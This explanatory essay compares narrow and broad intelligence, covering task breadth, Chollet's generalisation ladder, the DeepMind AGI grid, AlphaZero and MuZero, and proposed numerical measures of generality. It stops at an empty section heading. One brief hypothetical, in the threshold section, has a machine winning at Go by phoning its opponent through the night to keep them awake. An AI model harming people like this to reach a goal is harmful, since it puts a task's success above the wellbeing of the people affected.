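# Narrow and broad intelligence: a matter of degree, and where robots and people fall

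## What do "narrow" and "broad" mean when said of intelligence?

Intelligence is narrow when it works on one task or a few closely related tasks, and broad when it works, or can learn to work, on many tasks that have little in common. The two words describe the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them, so a narrow system may well be the best in the world at its one task. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the words mainly to contrast single-purpose programs with people, who are versatile. They more often say "general" than "broad", as in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for a machine with roughly the range of a human being.

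The standard example of narrow intelligence comes from chess. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, cannot even play checkers. A seven-year-old who knows the rules of both games but plays them badly would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue. But the child can play checkers and could learn a card game in an afternoon, and Deep Blue can do neither. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar comparison with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver cannot learn to build a hive, whereas a person can learn to do both by watching.

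### Five terms

A *task* is one thing to do, such as opening a given door. A *domain* is a family of related tasks, such as handling objects around the house. Nobody has settled where one task ends and the next begins. Chess can count as a single task or as a domain that includes openings, endgames and timed games, so any count of tasks depends partly on how one chooses to divide them.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations from which a system's training examples come. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using many labelled colour photographs, each 150 pixels square. Its training distribution is colour photographs of cats and dogs at that size. *Generalisation* is success in situations that differ from those in training, as when the same program correctly labels a photograph of a cat that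 was not among its examples. Chollet points out that some programs never generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not need to, because no position can be new to it or to its maker.

It matters how much a new situation differs from the old ones. For a system trained on photographs of cats, another similar photograph is a mild test. A pencil sketch of a cat falls outside the training distribution, so a good score on photographs is weak evidence of how well the system will do on sketches.

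*Transfer* means using what was learned on one task to do or learn another, as when a draughts player picks up chess faster because she already knows how to think a few moves ahead. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, treats a lack of transfer as typical of narrow systems. When the context or specification changes slightly, someone usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system, whereas people adapt on their own.

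Generalisation does not by itself make a system broad, because it can take place entirely within one task. A chess program cannot store a reply to every position, since there are far too many. In almost every game it has to compute good moves in positions that nobody foresaw, but these are all still chess positions.

### Breadth and level of skill

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) propose a grid with two axes, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. For all but the lowest grade of AI, they compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. A program's written English, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults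 rather than the whole population.

Their grid has several levels of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as the grid's example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The table below uses only two levels, which are enough to distinguish the ideas. "Weak" means about as good as an unskilled person, and "strong" means at least as good as the median skilled adult.

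| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of about 1970 that followed typed commands about toy blocks | AlphaGo |
| **Broad** | ChatGPT as it stood in September 2023 | A polymath such as Benjamin Franklin: printer, writer, experimenter and diplomat |

The ChatGPT entry is dated because the judgement behind it does not carry over to later models. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of that month competent at short essays and simple coding, and close to the unskilled level at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The seven-year-old with the two board games belongs in the same cell as ChatGPT. An ordinary adult would be a doubtful example for the last cell, because most adults are strong at only a handful of things compared with people who have practised them. Morris and colleagues knew of no public AI system that belonged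 in that cell when they drew up the grid.

The two axes are less independent than they look in the table. If breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target, then it depends on where the target is set, and a statement about breadth is incomplete without one. If the target is to play a legal game to the end, the child reaches it in two games and the chess program in one. If the target is to beat a good club player, the child reaches it in none and the program still reaches it in one.

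Some disagreements about AI are largely about how well a system must do a task before that task counts towards its breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, since they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out a wide range of tasks and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough at those things for its range to count. Both sides were judging much the same behaviour by different standards.

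The "general" column in the DeepMind grid covers only non-physical tasks, which matters for robots. Morris and colleagues accept that physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not require any for AGI, so a machine could qualify without being able to pick up a cup.

### Doing many things and learning many things

A system can be called "broad" because it can already do many things or because it can learn to do many things. Chollet finds both ideas through most of the history of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI by the tasks machines should do, which were those that would take intelligence if a person did them. A large enough collection of separate programs could satisfy this definition without any of them learning anything. John McCarthy, another founder, emphasized novelty. In a later paraphrase of his view, machines should do tasks "they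 have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

Ranking two systems by how many skills they have can give the opposite order from ranking them by their ability to learn new ones. Suppose a machine has forty fixed routines, and an apprentice has four skills but adds another every fortnight. The apprentice will take about seventeen months to overtake the machine. For most of that time the machine counts as broader by present skills, although the apprentice is the better learner from the start.

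Goertzel argued that the large language models of 2023, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, had a wider scope than any individual human mind because they covered so many of the tasks exemplified on the internet. He still called that scope closed, because people keep inventing things to do that nobody could have done a century earlier, and he did not expect the models to cope with contexts very unlike their training material. This view was contested at the time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions as a form of learning, and so as part of its generality.

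Chollet's case for putting learning first starts from chess players. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. We can't safely infer this about a program, because a developer can give it skill by building in knowledge or by supplying as much training data as it takes. The program's skill is then little evidence of what it could learn next. Chollet grants that present skill is the right thing to measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all that anyone wants.

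Published definitions often combine what a system can do with what it can learn. The entry on narrow AI at the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, contrasts a system that can *operate* only in a limited domain with one that can *learn* a broad range of tasks. The machine with forty unrelated routines fits neither description, because it operates in many domains but can't learn a broad range of tasks. Morris and colleagues are stricter and count a system as general only if it can learn new tasks.

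### Network, method, robot or team

Whether we call something "narrow" or "broad" also depends on what we are judging. Suppose a robot opens doors using a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The network only opens doors, so it is narrow. The learning method that produced it may be broader. If the same method is given recordings of people folding shirts, it may produce a network that folds shirts. The method then serves many tasks, although each network it produces serves only one and nothing in the door network helped with the shirts.

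A machine can have a wider range than any of its parts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, remark that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not submit a valid move, and that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. If the chess program were installed in the car, the combined machine could do both. But neither program would be broader, and the two would share nothing, so the machine would be no better able to learn a third task.

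If a robot can do many jobs because its makers retrain it for each one, much of its versatility belongs to the makers. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. If an engineer writes a rule for sliding doors and the robot then opens its first sliding door, it has shown system-centric but not developer-aware generalisation, because the engineer had seen sliding doors and planned for them.

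Chollet's historical example is ANALOGY, a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the problem himself and put the solution into the program, so on Chollet's account Evans was the one who solved the test. An even plainer example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which the DeepMind grid by Morris and colleagues lists as "general" among systems with no AI. The service is general because it farms out small jobs to people over the internet.

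Two observers can agree on everything a robot does and still disagree about whether it is narrow, because one is thinking of the trained network and the other of the company that keeps retraining it.

### Where the words come from

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize the term "narrow AI". In the passages from his 2005 book that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, it means AI that performs a specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". This definition includes a level of skill, so a weak chess program would not qualify as narrow AI, though it is as narrow as a strong one. Kurzweil also expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as its methods improved and developers combined them.

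In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted bats, calculators and chess programs, each of which outperforms people in one narrow domain, with machines that have enough general intelligence to stand in for humans "across the board". "General" here implies a comparison with humans, which the idea of range alone does not require.

The word "general" came into AI by a different route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel later found that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. He had misgivings about "general" because no real system will ever be totally general, but he noted that some can be more general than others.

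The meaning of "broad" is less settled. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses the word for a level between narrow and general. Chollet's "broad generalization" means handling unforeseen situations within one wide field of activity, such as driving or housework. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be broad in his sense, but narrow compared with a person who drives, cooks and keeps accounts.

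The worst confusion comes from "weak" and "strong" AI, which many writers use to mean narrow and general AI. Kurzweil paired "strong AI" with "narrow AI". Goertzel found this pairing awkward, but he liked "weak" even less as the opposite of "strong", since Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. His question was whether a machine has a mind, regardless of how many things it can do.

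Whether a claim is one of strong AI, in Searle's sense, doesn't depend on how broad a program's abilities are. Searle argued against claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. This ability is very narrow, but the claim that the program understood the story was still a claim of strong AI. Searle's argument applies equally to a machine that could match people at every task. If he is right that running a program is never enough for understanding, the machine's program would still not give it a mind.

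## Why say that breadth comes in degrees?

The words "narrow" and "broad" suggest two boxes, but most writers on the subject treat them as two ends of a scale. The argument for a scale has three premises:

1. No finite system does well at every task.
2. Every working system does well at some task.
3. Between these limits, some systems cover more tasks than others.

It follows that breadth comes in degrees.

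No finite system can do everything, if only because its memory is limited. A machine that can store a billion digits can't repeat back a random list of two billion. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has described an ideal agent, AIXI, designed to act as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. But AIXI is uncomputable, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, so no real computer could run it. A system at the narrow end, such as a thermostat, still does one thing.

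These two limits would still exist if every system were equally broad, so the argument depends on the claim that systems differ in how much they cover. The difference is clearest when one system can do everything another can, to the same standard, and more. For example, a calculator that adds and multiplies is broader than one that only adds. To rank two systems with quite different skills, we need some way of counting or weighing tasks. The argument doesn't supply one, so it shows that some systems are broader than others, but not that we can rank them all.

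*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reaches the same conclusion by comparing people with Deep Blue. Nobody can learn to play chess as well as the best programs, so human intelligence isn't universal, but people can learn and solve far more kinds of problem than Deep Blue could. The page roughly defines an intelligence as more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. It concedes that nobody has a mature theory of generality, or an agreed way of quantifying environments that would make this definition exact.

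### Four game-playing programs

Game-playing programs are a good test of the argument because it is fairly clear which games each one could play and how much work its makers had to redo for the next game.

Programs like Deep Blue, which won its match against Kasparov in 1997, judge a position with a formula. People choose features that matter in chess, such as the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns, and give each one a weight. The program adds up the weighted features, looks ahead through millions of possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best score. It also has a stored book of openings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes these parts in detail for Stockfish, a later champion program, and notes that Deep Blue had most of them too. Very little of this is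 useful in Go, which has no kings or pawns, so Deep Blue's makers would have had to replace most of the program for it to play Go.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of professional games and from games against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the version that played Lee took several months to train. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games and overtook that version after 36 hours of training. Both programs played only Go, and both relied on peculiarities of the game. For example, a Go position means the same thing if you rotate or reflect the board, so the programmers could turn each training position into eight.

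For AlphaZero, the next program, Silver and colleagues removed the parts that were specific to Go, leaving a method whose steps don't depend on which game is being played. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's results and its estimates come closer to how the games ended.

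The same method, with the same network design and almost the same settings, worked for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and had to give each copy the rules and a suitable way of representing positions and moves. A network trained on chess couldn't even take in a shogi position, because its inputs describe an eight-by-eight board and a shogi board is nine by nine.

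Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a strong chess program, after 4 hours. The shogi copy overtook the champion program Elmo in under 2 hours, and the Go copy took 8 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised processors generated games in parallel. The chess copy learned from 44 million games, far more than any person could play.

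MuZero, the last of the four, did not need to be given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three-part network in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One part turns the board or screen into an internal summary. Another uses that summary and a possible action to predict the next summary and any points scored. The third suggests actions and estimates how well things will turn out. MuZero can therefore plan ahead using its own model of the game, whereas AlphaZero needed the real rules. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and beat the previous best program's scores in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

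Schrittwieser and colleagues used different settings for board games and Atari games. They also report the amount of experience per game, which was 200 million frames of each Atari game for one version of their system. This suggests that they trained the system separately on each game, as was done with AlphaZero.

| Program | Games the method covered | Games one trained copy played | What people provided for each game |
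|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess | Chess | Rules, features to look for, opening book |
| AlphaGo | Go | Go | Rules, professional games, symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | One of the three | Rules, a format for positions and moves, a new training run |
| MuZero | Chess, shogi, Go, 57 Atari games | One of the sixty | A format for positions and actions, a new training run |

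The methods became much broader between Deep Blue and MuZero, going from one game to sixty, though the trained copies didn't become broader at all. If Anyone Builds It uses this history to show that some methods are more general than others, and the table supports that. But the website says that a variant of the Go algorithm broke chess records and that "the same algorithm" excelled at Atari games, which makes the change sound easier than it was. MuZero achieved the Atari results after its makers added a learned model that AlphaZero didn't have.

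### Memorised routes and maps

If one learner is broader than another, something about how it learns should explain why. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Her route to the hardware store starts with a left on Third Street and another left at the second traffic light. Beth studies a map of the town.

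Alice may be quicker on the routes she has memorised, because Beth has to stop and plan. But Beth can drive to places she has never visited and find a way around rush-hour traffic. In a town with 20 places to visit, Alice would need to memorise 190 routes to get from any place to any other, even if she could reverse each one. When a new shop opens, she needs 20 more routes, while Beth adds one point to her map.

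In the first week, both women might drive to the same three places and look equally capable. The difference shows only when they need to go somewhere else. There are also many levels of ability between theirs. For example, Alice could learn a map of her own neighbourhood and memorise routes for the rest of the town. Beth's map wouldn't help her in the next town, but her skill at reading maps would.

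### Chollet's ladder

Chollet's scale ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. Its lowest level contains systems with no generalisation, such as a noughts-and-crosses program that checks every position.

The next degree is *local generalisation*, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as the program that tells cats from dogs does. Its developer knew what sort of photographs it would get but not which ones. Chollet calls these "known unknowns".

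The next level is *broad generalisation*, which covers unforeseen situations across a whole field of related tasks. Chollet's example is a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The coffee might be in a tin, a jar or the freezer, and the machine might be one the robot's makers have never seen. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached this level. Driverless cars now make that less certain, at least for driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Waymo's cars as able to handle unexpected situations, though the cars may ask a person for help with unusual ones.

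*Extreme generalisation*, the top level, is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's example is people, and possibly some other animals. People learn to drive cars and write software, though their ancestors didn't evolve to do either. Chollet also mentions *universality*, which would cover any task that could practically be tackled in our universe, but he doesn't think it a reasonable goal for AI.

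Counting tasks can rank systems differently from Chollet's ladder. The ladder's local rung includes systems that handle a well-defined set of known tasks, so a machine containing all sixty of MuZero's trained copies would still be on it. The machine would play more games than any one copy, but its makers would have prepared it for every one of them. A robot that passed the coffee test would be higher up, even if it could do nothing outside the kitchen. The ladder therefore fits a view of breadth as an ability to learn, which Chollet also tries to measure directly, better than a view of breadth as a list of skills.

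### Two mistakes about degrees

Breadth comes in degrees, and perhaps nothing is perfectly general, but people and chess programs can still differ greatly in breadth. Noon is very different from midnight, even though no particular minute separates day from night. The mistake of thinking that two things can't be very different if there is no sharp line between them is called the continuum fallacy.

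It is true that narrow systems can beat broad ones at particular tasks. In fact, a trivial program can beat any intelligence whatsoever. Take a long random string of characters and publish only its hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A program with the string stored inside it can print the string on request. No person or machine could work it out from the hash alone. This shows that the program has one ability that everyone else lacks. It doesn't show that the program is anywhere near as broad as a person, who can learn chess, drive to the shop for milk and study physics. (Whether people are broad enough to deserve the word "general" is a separate dispute.)

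Progress need not be smooth just because breadth is a matter of degree. A scale defines the possible positions, but not how fast anything moves along it. A room's temperature is also a matter of degree, and it can rise slowly all morning and then quickly when somebody lights a fire. Morris and colleagues note that progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and that a system which acquires the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level much faster.

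Breadth can also jump because of where we set the passing score. Suppose a system scores between 45 and 49 points on each of thirty tasks, improves by one point a month on all of them, and needs 50 points for a task to count. At the start it can do none of the tasks, and five months later it can do all thirty. Someone who looked only at the number of tasks would see a sudden leap, even though the scores rose steadily. So before we say a system has suddenly become broad, we should check whether its scores jumped as well.

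### Is there a threshold?

There might be a point beyond which a small improvement in a system's abilities makes it much broader. The main reason to think so is the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species share well over nine-tenths of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large. But only people do mathematics, build ships and send probes to other planets. Evolution can't have prepared people for each of these activities separately, because their ancestors did none of them. It seems more likely that a fairly small number of changes to the brain made people better at learning many different things.

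This could happen if tasks that look different have a lot in common. Sailing a ship and forging a sword, for example, both involve breaking a long job into stages and correcting one's movements along the way. A brain that got better at planning and correction would get better at both tasks, and at many others it had never done.

Abilities might also be worth more in combination. Suppose a machine tries to win a game of Go by keeping its opponent awake the night before. It needs to know that people play badly when tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and how to place a call. If it lacks any one of these, the plan fails. Gaining the last missing piece of knowledge may therefore make many plans possible at once.

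One reason for doubt is that humans are only one case. Another is that the species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct, so a long series of small steps may look like one large one. Much of what people can do also depends on writing and teaching. Nobody could design a space probe without knowledge that other people collected over thousands of years, and human brains changed very little during most of that time. Some of the gap therefore built up long after the brain changes that supposedly caused it.

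The history of AI up to 2019 doesn't show an obvious threshold either. Chollet, writing that year, described it as a slow climb up his ladder. The methods behind AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero got broader in stages, and each stage required new work by engineers. Some people had expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play Go at the highest level. AlphaGo reached that level without it, which suggests that difficult tasks don't all depend on the same underlying abilities.

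The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that breadth can increase greatly without an equally large change in the brain. It is weaker evidence that the increase was sudden, and it doesn't indicate where a threshold for machines would be. A system that improved on many unrelated tasks at about the same time, without training on any of them, would be better evidence of a sudden increase. The improvement would have to appear in its scores as well as in the number of tasks on which it reached some target.

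### Two ways of grading breadth

The grid that Morris and colleagues proposed has five levels of performance above "No AI", but only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. ("Exceptional" was originally called "Virtuoso".)

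As a result, a program that plays one game and a program that plays sixty both count as narrow, though they differ greatly in breadth. But the performance levels partly reflect breadth. To count as Competent, a general system has to reach the 50th percentile on *most* cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 had done so on only a few, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging. A general system can therefore move up a level by becoming good at more things, without improving at what it already does well.

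*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several frameworks for judging claims about AGI, rates the grid highly for treating generality as a separate axis. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels is underspecified and that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* makes its "Broad" level a third column, for systems that do varied, complex tasks in several domains.

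Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further. They call the grid a valuable starting point, but they argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property" and that forecasts of a system's impact need to take the degree into account. Their scale has five levels above zero:

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
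| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human mental work | None of the four systems rated |
| G.5 | Do every human mental task | None of the four systems rated |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is closer to what the argument for degrees of breadth requires, because it separates AlphaGo from a car that has to steer, plan a route and obey traffic rules. But it is less clear about performance. The two lowest levels require "mastery" and the next two only successful operation, and they don't tie either term to a percentile, so the ratings are hard to check.

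The steps are also uneven. To get from G.1 to G.2, a system that plays one board game has to master some others. To get from G.3 to G.4, it may have to go from a handful of domains to more than half of everything people do with their minds. A system could add dozens of domains without leaving G.3. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at that level, although Claude could also operate a computer and carry out longer sequences of actions.

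## Can breadth be measured, and does it fit on one line?

A five-level scale can't show how much two systems on the same level differ in breadth. A numerical measure could, and researchers have proposed several. The four discussed here are based on success in every environment a computer could simulate, how success declines as problems get harder, how efficiently a system learns, and scores on tests of human abilities. All four require someone to decide which tasks count and how much, and that decision can change how the systems rank.

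### Success in every computable environment

The most ambitious measure comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, who described the ideal agent AIXI. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it has to deal with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action.

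One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a player who keeps count can notice the bias and change her guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

An agent's score is then:

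Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

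There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question about what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58, but few people would call 58 the intelligent guess. Giving simple environments more weight means that agents that make the simpler guess do better on average.

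The measure puts Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. The program keeps a table of how much reward followed each action in each situation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up simple regularities in a huge number of environments. Deep Blue does extremely well in one environment, but that environment has little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial regularities elsewhere. A learner that remembers the last two steps scores higher than the basic one. For example, it can learn a game that gives a reward only when the player switches between "up" and "down", which the basic program can't.

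This ranking agrees with the ordinary idea of breadth, but nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a long calculation can keep getting closer to the true value, but we can never know that it has reached it. The paper describes a preliminary attempt to turn an approximation into a practical test.

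Even if we could calculate K, the length of the shortest program would still depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter argued that this matters little, since a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, and K can't change by more than that length. But changing K by twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Suppose a language has a one-bit command for the game of chess. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most the other half. If Deep Blue earned the full reward at chess, a rival that earned nothing at chess couldn't beat it, even by being perfect at everything else. To exclude such a language, somebody would have to decide which languages are sensible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that intelligence on this measure, which Hutter helped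 to invent, is "entirely subjective".

The preference for simple environments is also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A description of a real kitchen would presumably take far more than 100 bits, so a robot could learn to cook in one and hardly improve its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzle suggests that a good guesser prefers simple explanations, but that doesn't mean simple environments matter more when we measure how much of the world an agent can handle.

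### Success as problems get harder

Universal intelligence combines how well an agent does with how many things it does. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate the two. They first imagine two agents with the same average score over six tasks. The first looks more general because it scores something on every task, while the second fails two completely.

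Sorting the problems by difficulty changes the comparison. The second agent consistently solved the easy problems and did much worse on the harder ones. The first made mistakes at every level of difficulty and got every problem of one kind wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore count the second agent as more general. By their definition, a perfectly general system solves all problems of any kind up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

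To measure this, they plot the share of problems a system solves, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. They then calculate:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- the position of the successes: M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of them are at high difficulty
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- generality: 1/S

The table applies these formulas to three invented systems and a set of problems whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

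| System | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 and nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three are equally capable. The system in the middle row might be a specialist. If half the problems at each level are arithmetic and half are geometry, a system that can do any arithmetic but no geometry will have exactly this record. Its success depends on the kind of problem, not its difficulty.

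Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs on puzzles that involve completing a series of letters. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions, such as every second letter of the alphabet. Both did very well overall, but they were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fitted their pattern and missed easy ones that didn't. On a different test, though, a group of simple learning programs was more general than a group of people with similar capability.

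Level and range can also vary independently among people. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes of varying difficulty, the correlation between capability and generality (adjusted for the range of difficulties) was only 0.03. People who were better at the mazes were therefore hardly more likely to be consistent on the easier ones.

A specialist and a merely unreliable system can look the same on this measure. A system that gets a random half of the problems right at every level has the same flat curve as the one that can do only arithmetic. To tell them apart, we have to look at which problems each one fails.

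The result also depends on how we measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow measures based on the problem itself, such as its size or the resources needed to solve it, or on how many others solve it. A calculator, for example, can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't fold towels. If we test it on both tasks and measure difficulty by how few people can do each one unaided, it succeeds at the hard task and fails the easy one, so its generality is very low. If we measure difficulty by the amount of computation required, multiplication becomes the easy task and folding the hard one, so the calculator looks perfectly general.

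The curve also covers only the problems in the test. A program that solves every chess problem up to a certain difficulty is perfectly general over chess problems, so we still need to decide how wide a set of problems to use.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defends this approach and argues that tests of language models should aim at generality instead of "intelligence". It argues that an average can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. But it also defines generality as expected performance over a given distribution of tasks, which is also an average. That definition is only as good as the distribution, and it doesn't specify which distribution to use.

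### Efficiency of learning

Chollet, whose ladder of generalisation appeared earlier, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The overall score is a weighted average over the tasks in a chosen scope. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test situations differ from the ones the system has prepared for.

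The score rates the learner, such as AlphaZero's training method. The learner produces a "skill program", such as the network that plays chess, which testers freeze and try on new situations. Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge and both reach club standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. Their skill programs are equally good, but the first learner made 100,000 times better use of each game.

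Skill therefore counts for little in the formula when it comes from built-in knowledge or from huge amounts of practice, such as AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess.

Chollet's formula is hard to put numbers into. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) object that his framework offers no quantitative measure of generalisation difficulty, and they propose the g-index as a substitute. The system being tested reads a task in English, such as finding and playing a video in a web browser, and writes a program as a network of ready-made steps. The scoring method compares this network with a correct reference program. It measures generalisation difficulty through a similar comparison with the training tasks, counting a task as harder the less it resembles its nearest neighbours in training.

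Every part of the g-index can be computed, but the index applies only to tasks that programs of this type can carry out. The scoring method compares the structure of two programs without running them, so a working program could lose marks for being built in an unusual way. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues restrict the available steps to make this less common.

Prior knowledge is no easier to measure, since nobody knows how to quantify the knowledge a person is born with. Chollet's own practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is an attempt to get around this problem with puzzles on coloured grids. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that all people have very early in life, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. If everyone taking the test has this knowledge, differences in score should depend less on what they knew beforehand.

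An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, so it doesn't directly measure efficiency. It may also be a poor guide to other kinds of performance. Dhar and colleagues compared language models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that higher ARC scores didn't necessarily go with better ratings. This is fairly weak evidence against ARC, because popularity with voters doesn't measure breadth either.

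Chollet chooses the tasks that people face, because he thinks these are the only ones we can meaningfully use at present. He doesn't claim that this set is neutral. He thinks the value of one scope of tasks over another is subjective, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale.

### Scores on ten human abilities

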